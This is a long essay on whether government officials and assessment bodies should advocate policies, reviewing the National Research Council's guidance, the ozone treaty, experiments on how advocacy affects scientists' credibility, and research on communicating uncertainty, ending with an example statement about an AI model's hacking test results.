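The philosopher Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, accepts that every message involves selecting facts but denies that all selection is persuasion. To inform someone is to pick the facts he would find relevant given his values, whereas to persuade him is to pick the facts that will produce a particular belief or action. For example, a leaflet might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 percent and carries a 0.1 percent risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative to the patient's existing risk and the second is absolute, which makes the benefit look far larger compared with the harm than it is. Brown calls this sneaky because the leaflet looks like balanced information.

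Her test is easier to apply to a patient than to a legislature, whose members want different things. An official who briefs legislators has to include the facts that matter to each side, and will do so imperfectly. But a fair-minded summary with some bias is still very different from a campaign. The argument that nobody can be neutral is a better reason for officials to disclose their choices than to stop trying to be balanced.

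The last argument for advocacy is that officials have a duty to protect the public. An official who knows that the law is too weak to do this and says nothing has arguably failed in that duty. The National Research Council reported that some regulators feel obliged to persuade elected officials when a new risk calls for public action. Avoiding advocacy can also trouble an official's conscience. In 2010, reviewers warned the leaders of the UN's climate panel against advocacy. The Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes* called this advice sound but very difficult to follow for anyone who understands how urgent the problem is.

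However, persuasion can also make it harder to protect people. A duty to protect them can justify persuasion, but not claims that go beyond the evidence. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, warn that an authority which plays down doubts about a vaccine's side effects may raise uptake now but reduce it later if side effects emerge. Researchers also struggle to run trials of school closures when officials will not publicly admit that the benefits are uncertain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration made the producers of two flu drugs, Relenza and Tamiflu, state on the packaging that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was free to claim that they reduced complications and saved lives.

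### The case for public education

Choosing a measure requires value judgments as well as expertise. Atmospheric chemists could show that CFCs were destroying ozone, but they had no special authority on how much of the burden poor countries should fairly carry. Those countries objected that rich ones had already enjoyed the benefits of refrigeration, and the negotiators gave them ten extra years to comply. Stanley Meiburg, a former acting deputy head of the EPA, told a House committee in January 2026 that science does not make decisions about risk, and that in a democracy the responsibility for value choices rests with Congress, the president and the officials he appoints.

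But Meiburg's list includes the heads of agencies. Whenever a regulator sets a limit on a pollutant, it makes a value judgment that the legislature has told it to make. This argument is therefore weaker for regulators than for assessment bodies, which nobody has asked to make such judgments.

Critics of advocacy also point out that officials are unelected and spend public money. A taxpayer who opposes compulsory radon tests cannot refuse to pay for a campaign for them or vote out the person who runs it. The National Research Council thought a stricter standard for officials was justified because they hold a public trust. An official may also give opinions on matters outside her expertise, and people may trust them. The climate scientists called this an abuse of authority, because a lay audience cannot tell where an expert's knowledge stops. A radiation specialist may sound as authoritative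 on property law as she does on radon.

Defenders of advocacy reply that elected politicians can overrule or dismiss an official who goes too far. This argument is weaker for independent agencies. McGarity judged agencies less accountable than legislatures, and independent agencies almost as unaccountable as courts. An agency's independence therefore weakens its case for campaigning, even though it also makes people believe the agency's evidence.

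Advocacy also lets politicians avoid responsibility for policy choices by attributing them to science. If an official announces that the evidence demands a ban, a minister who agrees with her need not defend its cost, and a minister who dislikes the ban is tempted to attack the evidence. Agency heads can also present their policy choices as scientific ones. McGarity describes one who fills an advisory committee with scientists whose conclusions he can predict and then appears to defer to them. He has made a policy choice by picking the panel, but outsiders see only a technical finding. These are mostly objections to disguised advocacy, and an official can meet them by saying that she prefers a measure and explaining why. Even then, a minister may avoid some awkward questions by saying that he followed her advice.

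Finally, a regulator who campaigns may seem to have made up her mind. She may soon have to rule on an application from a company she has criticised, or read public comments on a rule she has promoted. If she asks for a new law, it will often give her agency more staff and power, and she can't easily prove that this isn't her motive. But the public can see an official's interest and discount what she says accordingly, as it does with a company. There was also less reason to suspect the EPA's motives over CFCs. The State Department expected that without a treaty the courts would force the EPA to impose cuts on American industry, so the agency would probably have regulated CFCs anyway.

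Experiments on whether taking sides costs a speaker trust have had mixed results, so neither side can rest its case on credibility alone.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The council's 1989 committee held that officials may always inform people but may never deceive them. It also considered a blanket ban on advocacy by executive branch officials in public debates, but rejected it because these officials are sometimes the people best placed to alert the public to a hazard that may need government action.

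But the committee said that before officials try to influence citizens, a legitimate public process must have decided that using risk messages to change behaviour serves an important public purpose. The cigarette warnings easily meet this condition, while the 1976 nuclear pamphlets do not. The committee warned that vague appeals to an agency's mandate are often not enough.

The committee did not think officials could learn from research when to advocate. Surveys can measure which kinds of government influence Americans accept, but there is no practical way to know beforehand whether a particular campaign has enough political support. The committee conceded that the limit of acceptable advocacy is often clear only after someone has crossed it, which leaves officials in "an unpleasant position". It advised them to study what legislation, court rulings and elected politicians have said about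 their role, and to seek political approval before any unusually strong advocacy.

The condition does not fit all of the committee's own examples. The committee did not object to the EPA's radon campaign, which had only a general mandate. The officials who pressed for an ozone treaty did have some backing, because Congress had told the president in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 to negotiate agreements to protect the stratosphere, though it had not said how large any cuts should be. The committee's reasoning works better as a sliding scale, like its working principle about deception. The more an attempt at influence restricts people's freedom, the more approval it needs. On that scale, an official needs very little approval to urge the president to support a treaty, because the president can refuse, but a great deal to spend public money changing voters' minds about a bill.

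### A danger no legislature has debated

Taken literally, "legitimacy first" is circular when a danger is new, because the official who could describe the danger must wait for the legislature to debate it, and the legislature cannot debate a danger it has not heard of. But the official needs no special permission to inform people, and in some emergencies information is all that is needed.

After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, the White House put Thomas in charge of the American response and told him to hold a press conference the next morning. He assembled a team that night, with specialists from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other agencies, and held daily briefings for about ten days. Reporters began coming to the team for facts instead of interviewing people in the street. An interviewer from the EPA Alumni Association recalled trusting Thomas because he had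 not pretended that everything was fine. This case was easier than many because the radiation that reached the United States was too weak to affect health and nobody had to choose between disputed measures.

The difficult cases are those where people must act before a proper debate can finish. Oxman and colleagues argue that persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is large and when one person's behaviour endangers others, and harder to justify when the balance of benefits and harms is uncertain. New dangers may well be both large and uncertain. In such cases, they argue that a credible threat of serious harm can justify an urgent message as a precaution, provided that the message is proportionate and the authorities keep studying what they do not know. Brown also allows for persuasion in emergencies, mainly where third parties could suffer. Both were writing about health behaviour such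 as wearing masks, and their arguments do not automatically apply to a campaign for a law.

Evidence can change quickly, as it has in artificial intelligence. The team behind the international report on AI safety published its first edition in January 2025 and an interim update that October. By then the team thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A legislature that spends two years on a bill may be debating systems that companies have already replaced.

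Officials can gain legitimacy more quickly than through a full legislative debate. An elected superior can approve a campaign in days. Reagan took less than a week after the June meeting, although his officials had been arguing for months. A legislature can also decide in advance what officials may say and do once the evidence reaches an agreed level. Oxman and colleagues recommend settling such procedures, and finding ways to involve the public, before an emergency begins.

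An official can also propose a temporary or adjustable measure, so that legislators commit themselves to less before they have had their debate. Thomas and his staff admitted that the ozone science was uncertain, so they proposed a 50 percent cut with regular reviews, at which governments could tighten the limits as they learned more about the chemistry, the substitutes and the costs. Talks with industry had convinced Thomas that companies could develop substitutes but would invest only if they were sure of a market, so the first cut had to be large enough to create one.

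With these allowances, the rule can work for a fast-moving danger if someone with democratic authority is willing to listen. If no one is, the rule allows the official to keep publishing evidence but not to start a public campaign.

### Between explaining and campaigning

An official who finds both sets of arguments partly convincing can limit her recommendations to measures within her mandate. An accident investigator may call for a new cockpit alarm but not for a change in airline taxes. McGarity's account of where policy should come from supports this position. The head of an agency can openly err on the side of safety if Congress has told the agency to do so, but not if Congress has told it to emphasise a product's benefits. But many statutes are vague, and a new danger may fall outside all of them.

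An official can also label her value judgments. On radon, she might say that the measurements show which houses are dangerous, and add that she personally thinks a compulsory test is worth the cost because tenants and buyers can't protect themselves. Listeners who care more about the cost then know where they disagree with her. Oxman and colleagues think authorities should also publish their reasons for trying to persuade people at all.

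The public may not separate an official's personal views from those of the body she represents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which endorses no particular policy. At its launch he told Transformer that safeguards were falling behind and that this left the matter to policymakers. Then, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Both statements appeared in the same article. The guidance that the IPCC (2011) adopted for its own spokespeople says that the public and the media often miss the difference between a person's roles, and that the most senior people should take the most care. One climate scientist told Messling and colleagues that reporters do not interview random citizens off the street. A full-time agency head should assume that people will take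 almost anything she says in public about her subject as the agency's view.

Setting out several options, as Pielke's honest broker does, avoids some of this trouble. The paper that Reagan initialled in June 1987 listed the possible American positions on the treaty and showed which departments supported each. Staff of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, not the EPA, had written it, and Reagan could see the EPA's preference next to Hodel's. An official can advocate fairly freely in that setting because her opponents can answer her in the same document. The danger is that whoever draws up the list can leave out a good option or bury it among bad ones.

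The assessor can also leave advocacy to others. On ozone, scientists from NASA and another federal agency helped assess the evidence, and a delegation of scientists travelled abroad to explain it. Economists compared costs and benefits, the EPA and the State Department argued for the treaty, and the NRDC went to the newspapers. The IPCC permits a looser separation, letting outside groups adapt its findings for their own audiences but not present the result as a joint product. The separation must be real, because an agency that secretly drafts its supporters' messages is engaging in covert propaganda.

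McGarity doubted that separation could keep policy out of assessment. He predicted that people would fight over who sat on an independent panel of scientists, and that its members would fill gaps in the evidence with their own policy views. Leaving advocacy to others also works only if others are able to do it. When an assessment body is the only one that understands a danger, its head can take the evidence privately to a minister or legislative committee with the power to act. The head can explain what would happen under each option, including doing nothing, and ask the minister or committee to make the public case for whichever option they choose.

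## What recommending a policy does to credibility

Much of the case against advocacy depends on the prediction that people will stop trusting an official who takes sides. Researchers have tested this mainly with scientists as the speakers. They give people messages from the same speaker with and without a recommendation, then ask how credible the speaker seems, meaning how expert, honest and well-meaning.

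In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University wrote six Facebook posts for a fictional Dr Dave Wilson. According to Jacobs in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they recruited 1,235 Americans. They told some that Wilson was a climate scientist and others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station, then showed each person one post. The most neutral post reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Others added the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of two policies, or urged action without saying what kind. One of the last two called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants, and the other called for more nuclear plants.

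Wilson lost credibility only when he called for building nuclear plants, and then "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. In a 2014 poll, just over half of Americans opposed building such plants. Kotcher's team guessed that readers suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power, but they may have rated him lower simply because they disliked the proposal.

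This is good evidence that advocacy does not destroy trust by itself, but the test was mild. One of the researchers pointed out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants saw only a short post about an interview, not the interview in which Wilson made his case. They also rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether he advocated or not, so staying neutral alone would not have won them over. Simon Donner, who proposed the continuum between science and advocacy, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they like, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

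### Flu shots, marijuana and the weather

Beall and colleagues, a team that included Kotcher, then examined how much the effect on credibility depends on the measure recommended. Their opinion articles about flu were part of a larger experiment with 2,453 American adults in late 2015. Each participant read a short extract by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Every topic had an information-only version, one recommending a mild measure and one recommending a controversial measure. Participants then rated Wilson on nine qualities, such as honesty, intelligence and care for society, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 8. The overall average was 5.77.

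The table shows the change in Wilson's score compared with information alone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, meaning one that would rarely occur by chance.

| Topic | Mild measure | Controversial measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Wilson's credibility fell significantly only when he asked for compulsory flu shots. The fall was about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was 1.42. A drop of that size from the overall average would still leave him well above the middle of the scale. His credibility rose when he asked for severe weather alerts, tax rebates for solar panels, and limits on building near the coast, but these three gains were smaller and statistically weaker.

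Controversy alone does not seem to explain the results. Participants in a separate test had rated the coastal limits much more controversial than the weather alerts, yet recommending the limits helped Wilson about as much as recommending the alerts. Beall and colleagues suggest that the vaccine mandate had a different effect because it would affect everyone's body, whereas few people own land by the sea. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, and the policies differed in other ways too. Participants' political ideology did not explain the pattern.

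The credibility scale had eight buttons but only seven labels, numbered 1 to 7, which appeared in the gaps between the buttons. Everyone saw the same scale, so this flaw probably didn't create the differences between groups, but it makes the averages harder to interpret. A bigger problem for officials is that nobody argued with Wilson, whereas an agency head who asked for compulsory flu shots would quickly face public opposition.

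### What people think the speaker wants

Beall and colleagues also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. Whenever he recommended something, readers became more likely to think he wanted to persuade people to act. But readers who thought this rated him no less credible on any topic, and slightly more credible on flu and climate change.

Readers' beliefs about whether Wilson wanted to serve the public and whether he was relying on the scientific evidence mattered much more. Those who thought he was promoting himself rated him lower. The mild measures made him look more eager to serve the public on every topic except marijuana. When he asked for compulsory flu shots, he looked less interested in informing or serving the public and more driven by his political views.

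These links do not prove that suspicion about motives caused the loss of credibility, because the researchers could randomly assign the articles but not people's beliefs about motives. Someone who hates compulsory vaccination may rate both Wilson's motives and his honesty lower for that reason. Still, *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in scientific experts during the coronavirus pandemic, also suggests that perceived motives affect trust. Competence was central to people's trust, but they also trusted scientists more if the scientists seemed concerned with the needs of ordinary people. It is harder for an official to give that impression when her agency stands to gain from the law she proposes.

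Trust also depends on what people expect scientists to do. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly aim to inform the public, and others that they mostly aim to persuade it. Participants then read either an informative or a persuasive message. According to Beall and colleagues' summary, trust rose when the message matched what people expected and fell when it did not, even when people expected persuasion and got plain information.

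van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, take this to mean that scientists who are open about their motives avoid the loss of trust. That goes a little further than the experiment. Rabinovich and colleagues changed what people believed about climate scientists in general, and a speaker who admits halfway through a controversy that she wants to persuade people may not get the same benefit.

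If the finding holds for organisations, the National Transportation Safety Board loses little credibility by making recommendations, because people expect it to make them. An assessment body that has spent years only describing risks would surprise people with its first recommendation, and could lose more credibility. A body that may want to make recommendations later would do better to say so when it starts work than during its first big dispute.

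In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues ran an experiment in which 996 Dutch adults read about the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, a fictional professor gave only the facts, while in another he also told everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and caring. The difference was tiny, with average scores for all the versions tested between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7.

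The advocate had also said that he had removed his own tiles and that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate, so his example or his candour may have helped him more than his advice did. Readers seemed to split even on this mild subject, as those who worried little about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower than the neutral professor. The advocate's readers also felt no more inclined to change their gardens.

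### Party politics and protest

In this research, the largest loss of trust followed the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

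Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 of a standard deviation, about three times the effect of Wilson's call for compulsory flu shots. Trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, about 37 percent of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 of a standard deviation.

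The endorsement barely raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature*, and Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure that the journal had made one. This fits Rabinovich and colleagues' finding that people react badly to a message they do not expect.

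Few agency heads would endorse a candidate, and in many countries it would be illegal. But after an official recommends a safety measure, one party may adopt it as a cause, and some voters may then see her as a supporter of that party. Zhang's experiment suggests that this could reduce trust in her, though it did not test this situation. It also measured trust immediately after people read about the endorsement, so the effect may have faded.

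Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, studied rallies and civil disobedience. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about two environmental scientists. One went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other wrote articles and gave interviews. People rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists about equally. These small differences may not be due to activism alone, because the activist also said he or she saw no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert".

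The second experiment, with 636 Americans, compared a scientist who taught and did research with one whom police had arrested for blocking trains. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence in the scientist's findings was 6.71 for the activist and 8.15 for the other scientist. People also trusted the whole research field somewhat less after reading about the activist. The losses were greater among people who already trusted science less and among those further to the political right. But the average participant still viewed the activist favourably.

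Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) surveyed 2,856 Americans for *Out of the labs and into the streets* and, as Thürmer and colleagues summarise, found no sign that scientists who joined a protest lost more credibility than scientists who only endorsed it. This does not contradict the previous point, because the survey did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether. It therefore could not show how much credibility scientists lost by joining or endorsing the protest.

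The political scientist Jon Krosnick obtained a more alarming result when he showed some viewers footage of real climate scientists explaining only the science, and showed others footage that also included a call to action. Among 548 viewers with lower incomes or no education beyond high school, 48 percent trusted the scientist without the call to action and 32 percent with it. Support for the government doing a lot about warming also fell, from 62 percent to 49 percent. Neeley (2013) reported these figures from a news article in *On Advocacy and Trust in Science*, while Krosnick was still collecting data. They therefore deserve less weight than the published experiments, but they illustrate how an average can hide a large loss in one group.

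Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* reports that a 2026 review of research on climate advocacy by scientists found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms credibility. The effects it did find tended to be modest in either direction. The experiments suggest that scientists usually lose no credibility when they recommend a popular measure, but may lose a good deal when they demand an unpopular one or break the law to make a point.

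### What people say they want

In surveys, most people like the idea of scientists taking part in policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries, a majority trusted scientists and thought they should be more involved in society and policymaking. Thürmer and colleagues report that about 54 percent of people worldwide supported advocacy by scientists and 20 percent opposed it.

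Americans are more divided. In a Pew Research Center survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 51 percent said that scientists should take an active role in public policy debates, with 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans saying so. The wording of the question also matters. When Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people for a 2021 study, 74 percent of the Americans and 70 percent of the Germans thought that climate scientists should actively advocate for specific climate policies. The same study found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy.

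These answers are a poor guide to how people will react to a particular recommendation. Someone who tells a pollster that scientists should speak up may be picturing a scientist who agrees with them. One of Cologna's co-authors accepted in the Scientific American column *The public wants scientists to be more involved in policy debates* that people can react differently to an abstract principle and to an example of it, and that endorsing a specific policy may sometimes weaken trust. Kotcher's participants tolerated a call to limit emissions from coal plants but not a call for more nuclear plants, and answers to a general question about scientists in politics would not have predicted that difference.

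Surveys can also make advocacy look riskier than it is. Only about half of Americans say they want scientists in policy debates, yet most of the recommendations that Kotcher's and Beall's teams tested did not measurably reduce Wilson's credibility. Perhaps people who object to advocacy in principle hardly notice it when the recommended policy seems sensible.

### From scientists to officials

None of these experiments tested the head of an agency. The closest is *Endorsements vs. information*, which tested endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, before any vaccine was available. About two-thirds of Americans already intended to get vaccinated. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute for infectious disease research, raised that share by 5.5 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Republicans and Democrats reacted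 to it similarly. An endorsement from President Trump lowered the share by more than 9 points on average and divided people by party. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the drop caused by Trump's.

This result is encouraging for officials with medical or technical expertise, but the study measured whether people meant to get vaccinated, not whether they trusted Fauci afterwards. He was also giving advice on personal health, an ordinary part of a health official's job. Campaigning for a law that compels people to do something is different, and Wilson's call for compulsory flu shots did badly.

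Officials also differ from Wilson in ways that could make a recommendation more or less damaging to their credibility. Nobody had heard of Wilson, whereas an agency head may have a long record that people like or resent. She may also have the power to fine the companies she criticises, and she will speak on the same subject many times. Almost all the experiments used a single message and measured the reaction immediately. Van Sebille and colleagues did not follow their readers afterwards, and could only speculate about the effect of hearing from scientists repeatedly. Small losses of credibility could add up over the years, or people could get used to an outspoken official and stop minding.

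Officials depend on outside experts, legislators and the companies they oversee, whose trust may matter more than the general public's. Similarly, the climate scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed worried chiefly about losing credibility with other scientists, who judge their work and decide whether to support it. If the director of the AI Security Institute campaigned for a law that AI companies opposed, the companies might share fewer of their new models with the institute. A public opinion survey would not reveal that damage, just as it would not have revealed the anger in Congress over the 1976 nuclear pamphlets.

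### When a recommendation is cheap or costly

On this evidence, the official with the radon measurements would risk very little by advising people to buy test kits. The advice forces nobody to do anything, and most people are likely to find it sensible and expect an environmental agency to give it. She might gain some credibility, as Wilson did when he asked for weather alerts, because people may take practical advice as a sign that she cares about them.

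The effect of recommending compulsory tests before a sale is harder to predict. Like the coastal building limits, the tests directly affect only some owners at any one time, but they also take away a choice, as compulsory flu shots do. Her recommendation would probably damage her credibility more if one political party took up the tests as its cause, or if people thought she mainly wanted a bigger agency. The risk would be greater still if she led a body that had always promised to stay out of policy. She could reduce the risk by setting out several options before naming the one she prefers. Messling and colleagues cite research suggesting that scientists can gain trust by presenting policy advice as options instead of imperatives.

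Before she announces a recommendation, her agency could run its own experiment. It could show one group of people the findings alone and another group the findings with the recommendation, then ask both how much they trust the agency. Beall and colleagues had about 200 people for each version, which was enough to detect the loss of credibility over flu shots. She would need more than that to look separately at people who already distrust the agency, and Zhang's and Thürmer's results suggest that she is most likely to find a loss among them.

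A regulator who expects a measure to save many lives can reasonably recommend it even if people then trust the regulator a little less. An assessment body can less easily accept that loss of trust, because it has influence only as long as people believe its findings.

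## Writing a risk statement that informs

An assessment body that depends on people believing its findings still has to write them up, and habit works against it. Government writers often start from the message they want to get across and choose facts to support it. Blastland and colleagues (2020), a team that included the statistician David Spiegelhalter, proposed five rules for experts who want to help people decide for themselves:

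1. Inform people's choices instead of pushing them towards one.
2. Give the benefits and harms of each option, without treating weak evidence as equal to strong evidence.
3. State the uncertainties.
4. State how good the evidence is.
5. Correct likely misunderstandings and false claims in advance.

Officials tend to fear that if they admit to harms and doubts, people will trust them less and fewer will support a sensible measure. The first worry is mostly unfounded, but the second has some basis.

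### Trust and persuasion

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested all five rules together by rewriting official British messages (*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*). In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. About a third read a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website, which called the vaccines safe and effective and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. Another third read a balanced text that presented vaccination as a personal choice. It gave the results of a typical trial and the frequency of common side effects, said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and explained that the vaccines do not alter DNA. The rest read a lightly edited version.

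On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the balanced information 5.39 for trustworthiness and the persuasive information 5.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally willing to get vaccinated.

In a second experiment, 1,034 adults read about a possible new nuclear power plant. The persuasive text, drawn from government policy papers, promised reliable low-carbon power, 10,000 jobs and falling construction costs. The balanced text kept the benefits but added that nuclear power costs more per unit of energy than renewables, that the waste needs long-term storage, and that the job figures were low-quality estimates. This time people trusted the balanced information more (4.92 to 4.70) and also trusted its producers more (4.63 to 4.35). But readers of the persuasive text were more in favour of building the plant.

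The two experiments gave different results on trust largely because the participants started with different opinions. In both, people who were sceptical or neutral about the technology trusted the balanced text more, while enthusiasts trusted the two texts about equally. Most participants in the first experiment already thought the vaccines safe and effective, so there were few sceptics to affect the average. In the second, opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided. The keenest supporters of vaccination, about 14 percent of the first sample, trusted the balanced text slightly less, but they trusted both texts highly.

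The nuclear result suggests that honesty may not be the best way to persuade. Support for the plant was higher among people who read the persuasive text than among those who read the balanced one. This was true of both sceptics and enthusiasts, even though the sceptics trusted the persuasive text less. Kerr and colleagues could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced text had lowered it, because they had not asked participants beforehand whether they supported the plant. In medicine, *Navigating doubt* (2026) similarly reports that people thought a new treatment less effective, and were less willing to accept it, when a message mentioned uncertainty about it.

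An official therefore has to decide which result she wants more. If her job is to educate the public, lower support for the plant is not a failure. If a minister has already decided to build the plant and asks her to win people over, the balanced text may lose him support. An assessment body should usually accept that loss, because it will need the doubters to believe its next finding too.

But the gain in trust was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and participants did not know who had written the texts. No one tested the kind of message many officials would like to write, which sets out all the evidence fairly and then openly recommends the plant.

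People do not reliably rate a transparent message as the most trustworthy. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 763 Germans who were hesitant about the vaccines to rank four messages by trustworthiness. About 28 percent ranked first a message that gave both benefits and harms as absolute numbers, while 29 percent ranked first a bare claim of 90 percent effectiveness. Participants who felt that officials had left something out most often said that detailed figures on side effects were missing. A better reason to include such figures than gaining trust is that people want them and can use them.

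### Ranges and vague doubts

How an official expresses uncertainty seems to matter more than whether she mentions it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people statistics such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, 1,484,000. Some saw only that number, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

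Across four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely changed trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. The researchers then ran a test with 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

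The vague sentence probably does worse because readers cannot tell how large the doubt is. "Somewhat higher" could mean a thousand people or half a million. The word "estimated", on the other hand, conveys almost no doubt. People who saw it thought the number no less certain than did people who had not seen it, so a writer who adds it may wrongly believe that she has disclosed the uncertainty.

van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. They may not have known what a wide range would look like. An official should therefore give the range and also say whether it is wide enough to affect a decision.

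The pattern held in the first months of the pandemic. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10 to 34 percent, slightly reduced trust in the figure but had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty slightly reduced trust in both. In a follow-up in Britain, ranges did not measurably reduce trust, even when the figure was a forecast of deaths. This result is useful to officials who have to make forecasts, though none of the ranges increased trust.

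*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the experiments showed no effect. Only six of the 28 used a government institution as the source, according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), so there is less evidence about officials than the total suggests.

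Reporting disagreement among experts may do more harm than admitting gaps in knowledge. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* found that most of the harmful effects came from experiments that showed scientists in conflict. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a very small gain in credibility when communicators admitted gaps in knowledge, but a small negative effect when they reported disagreement. An official still cannot hide a real dispute, but she can say exactly what the experts disagree about and what they all accept, so that readers do not mistake a dispute about one number for ignorance of the whole subject.

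An official should also expect people who already agree with her to complain about her caveats. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, gave Americans evidence for or against a link between COVID-19 vaccines and facial paralysis, and ran a similar experiment on extreme weather. Mentioning uncertainty lowered people's trust when the evidence fitted what they already believed and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. If an AI agency reports a dangerous capability with caveats, people who were already worried may accuse it of hedging, while sceptics may become a little more willing to listen.

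Most of these experiments measured trust immediately, but the main benefit of candour may come later, when the facts change. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* compared confident and cautious announcements about a new vaccine. Participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced. Trust in the government speaker generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard the cautious version, according to the summary in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. The cautious version gave a range and explained why the figure was uncertain. Including the explanation was sensible because a range alone can worry people and reduce their understanding.

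Officials sometimes adjust a number to suit their audience. Wegwarth and colleagues recount that Anthony Fauci raised his public estimate in several steps, from 60–70 percent to 85 percent, of the share of Americans who needed vaccination for herd immunity. He later explained that he had based his estimates partly on what he felt the public would accept. If he had given a wide range at the start, he could have adjusted his estimate within it as the evidence changed.

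### Drafting a statement about an AI model

Suppose an agency tests whether a new AI model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. Its predecessor, with the same tools and time limit, succeeded in 3 of 40. The agency's staff have to write a public statement about these results.

Officials should start with what they tested and what happened, such as "A new AI model broke into a simulated company network in 12 of 40 attempts." The claim that "AI can now hack companies" is an alarming inference from that finding.

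The statement should then give the absolute numbers, which are a 30 percent success rate for the new model and 7.5 percent for the older one. Staff should use these figures rather than write that the model "often" succeeds, because people interpret such words very differently from the numbers behind them. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, a common heart drug. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18 percent on average, compared with 2.1 percent among those who saw the equivalent number. Counts should also share a denominator, because *Beyond Fracture Probability* warns that people tend to focus on the first number and can see "10 out of 100" as different from "1 out of 10". Both models had 40 attempts, so their counts already share one.

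A statement also needs a time frame, which writers easily forget. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found that 157 of 198 leaflets and similar aids for patients gave absolute risks, but only 68 gave the period the risks covered. For radon, the period might be a lifetime in the house. For the AI test, it is the time the model had for each attempt.

Readers can use the comparison with the older model to see whether anything has changed. The statement should give both rates, or the difference of 22.5 percentage points, before any ratio. The format can change decisions. *Medicines and society* (2025) notes that patients are often less likely to accept a preventive medicine when they learn its benefit in absolute rather than relative terms.

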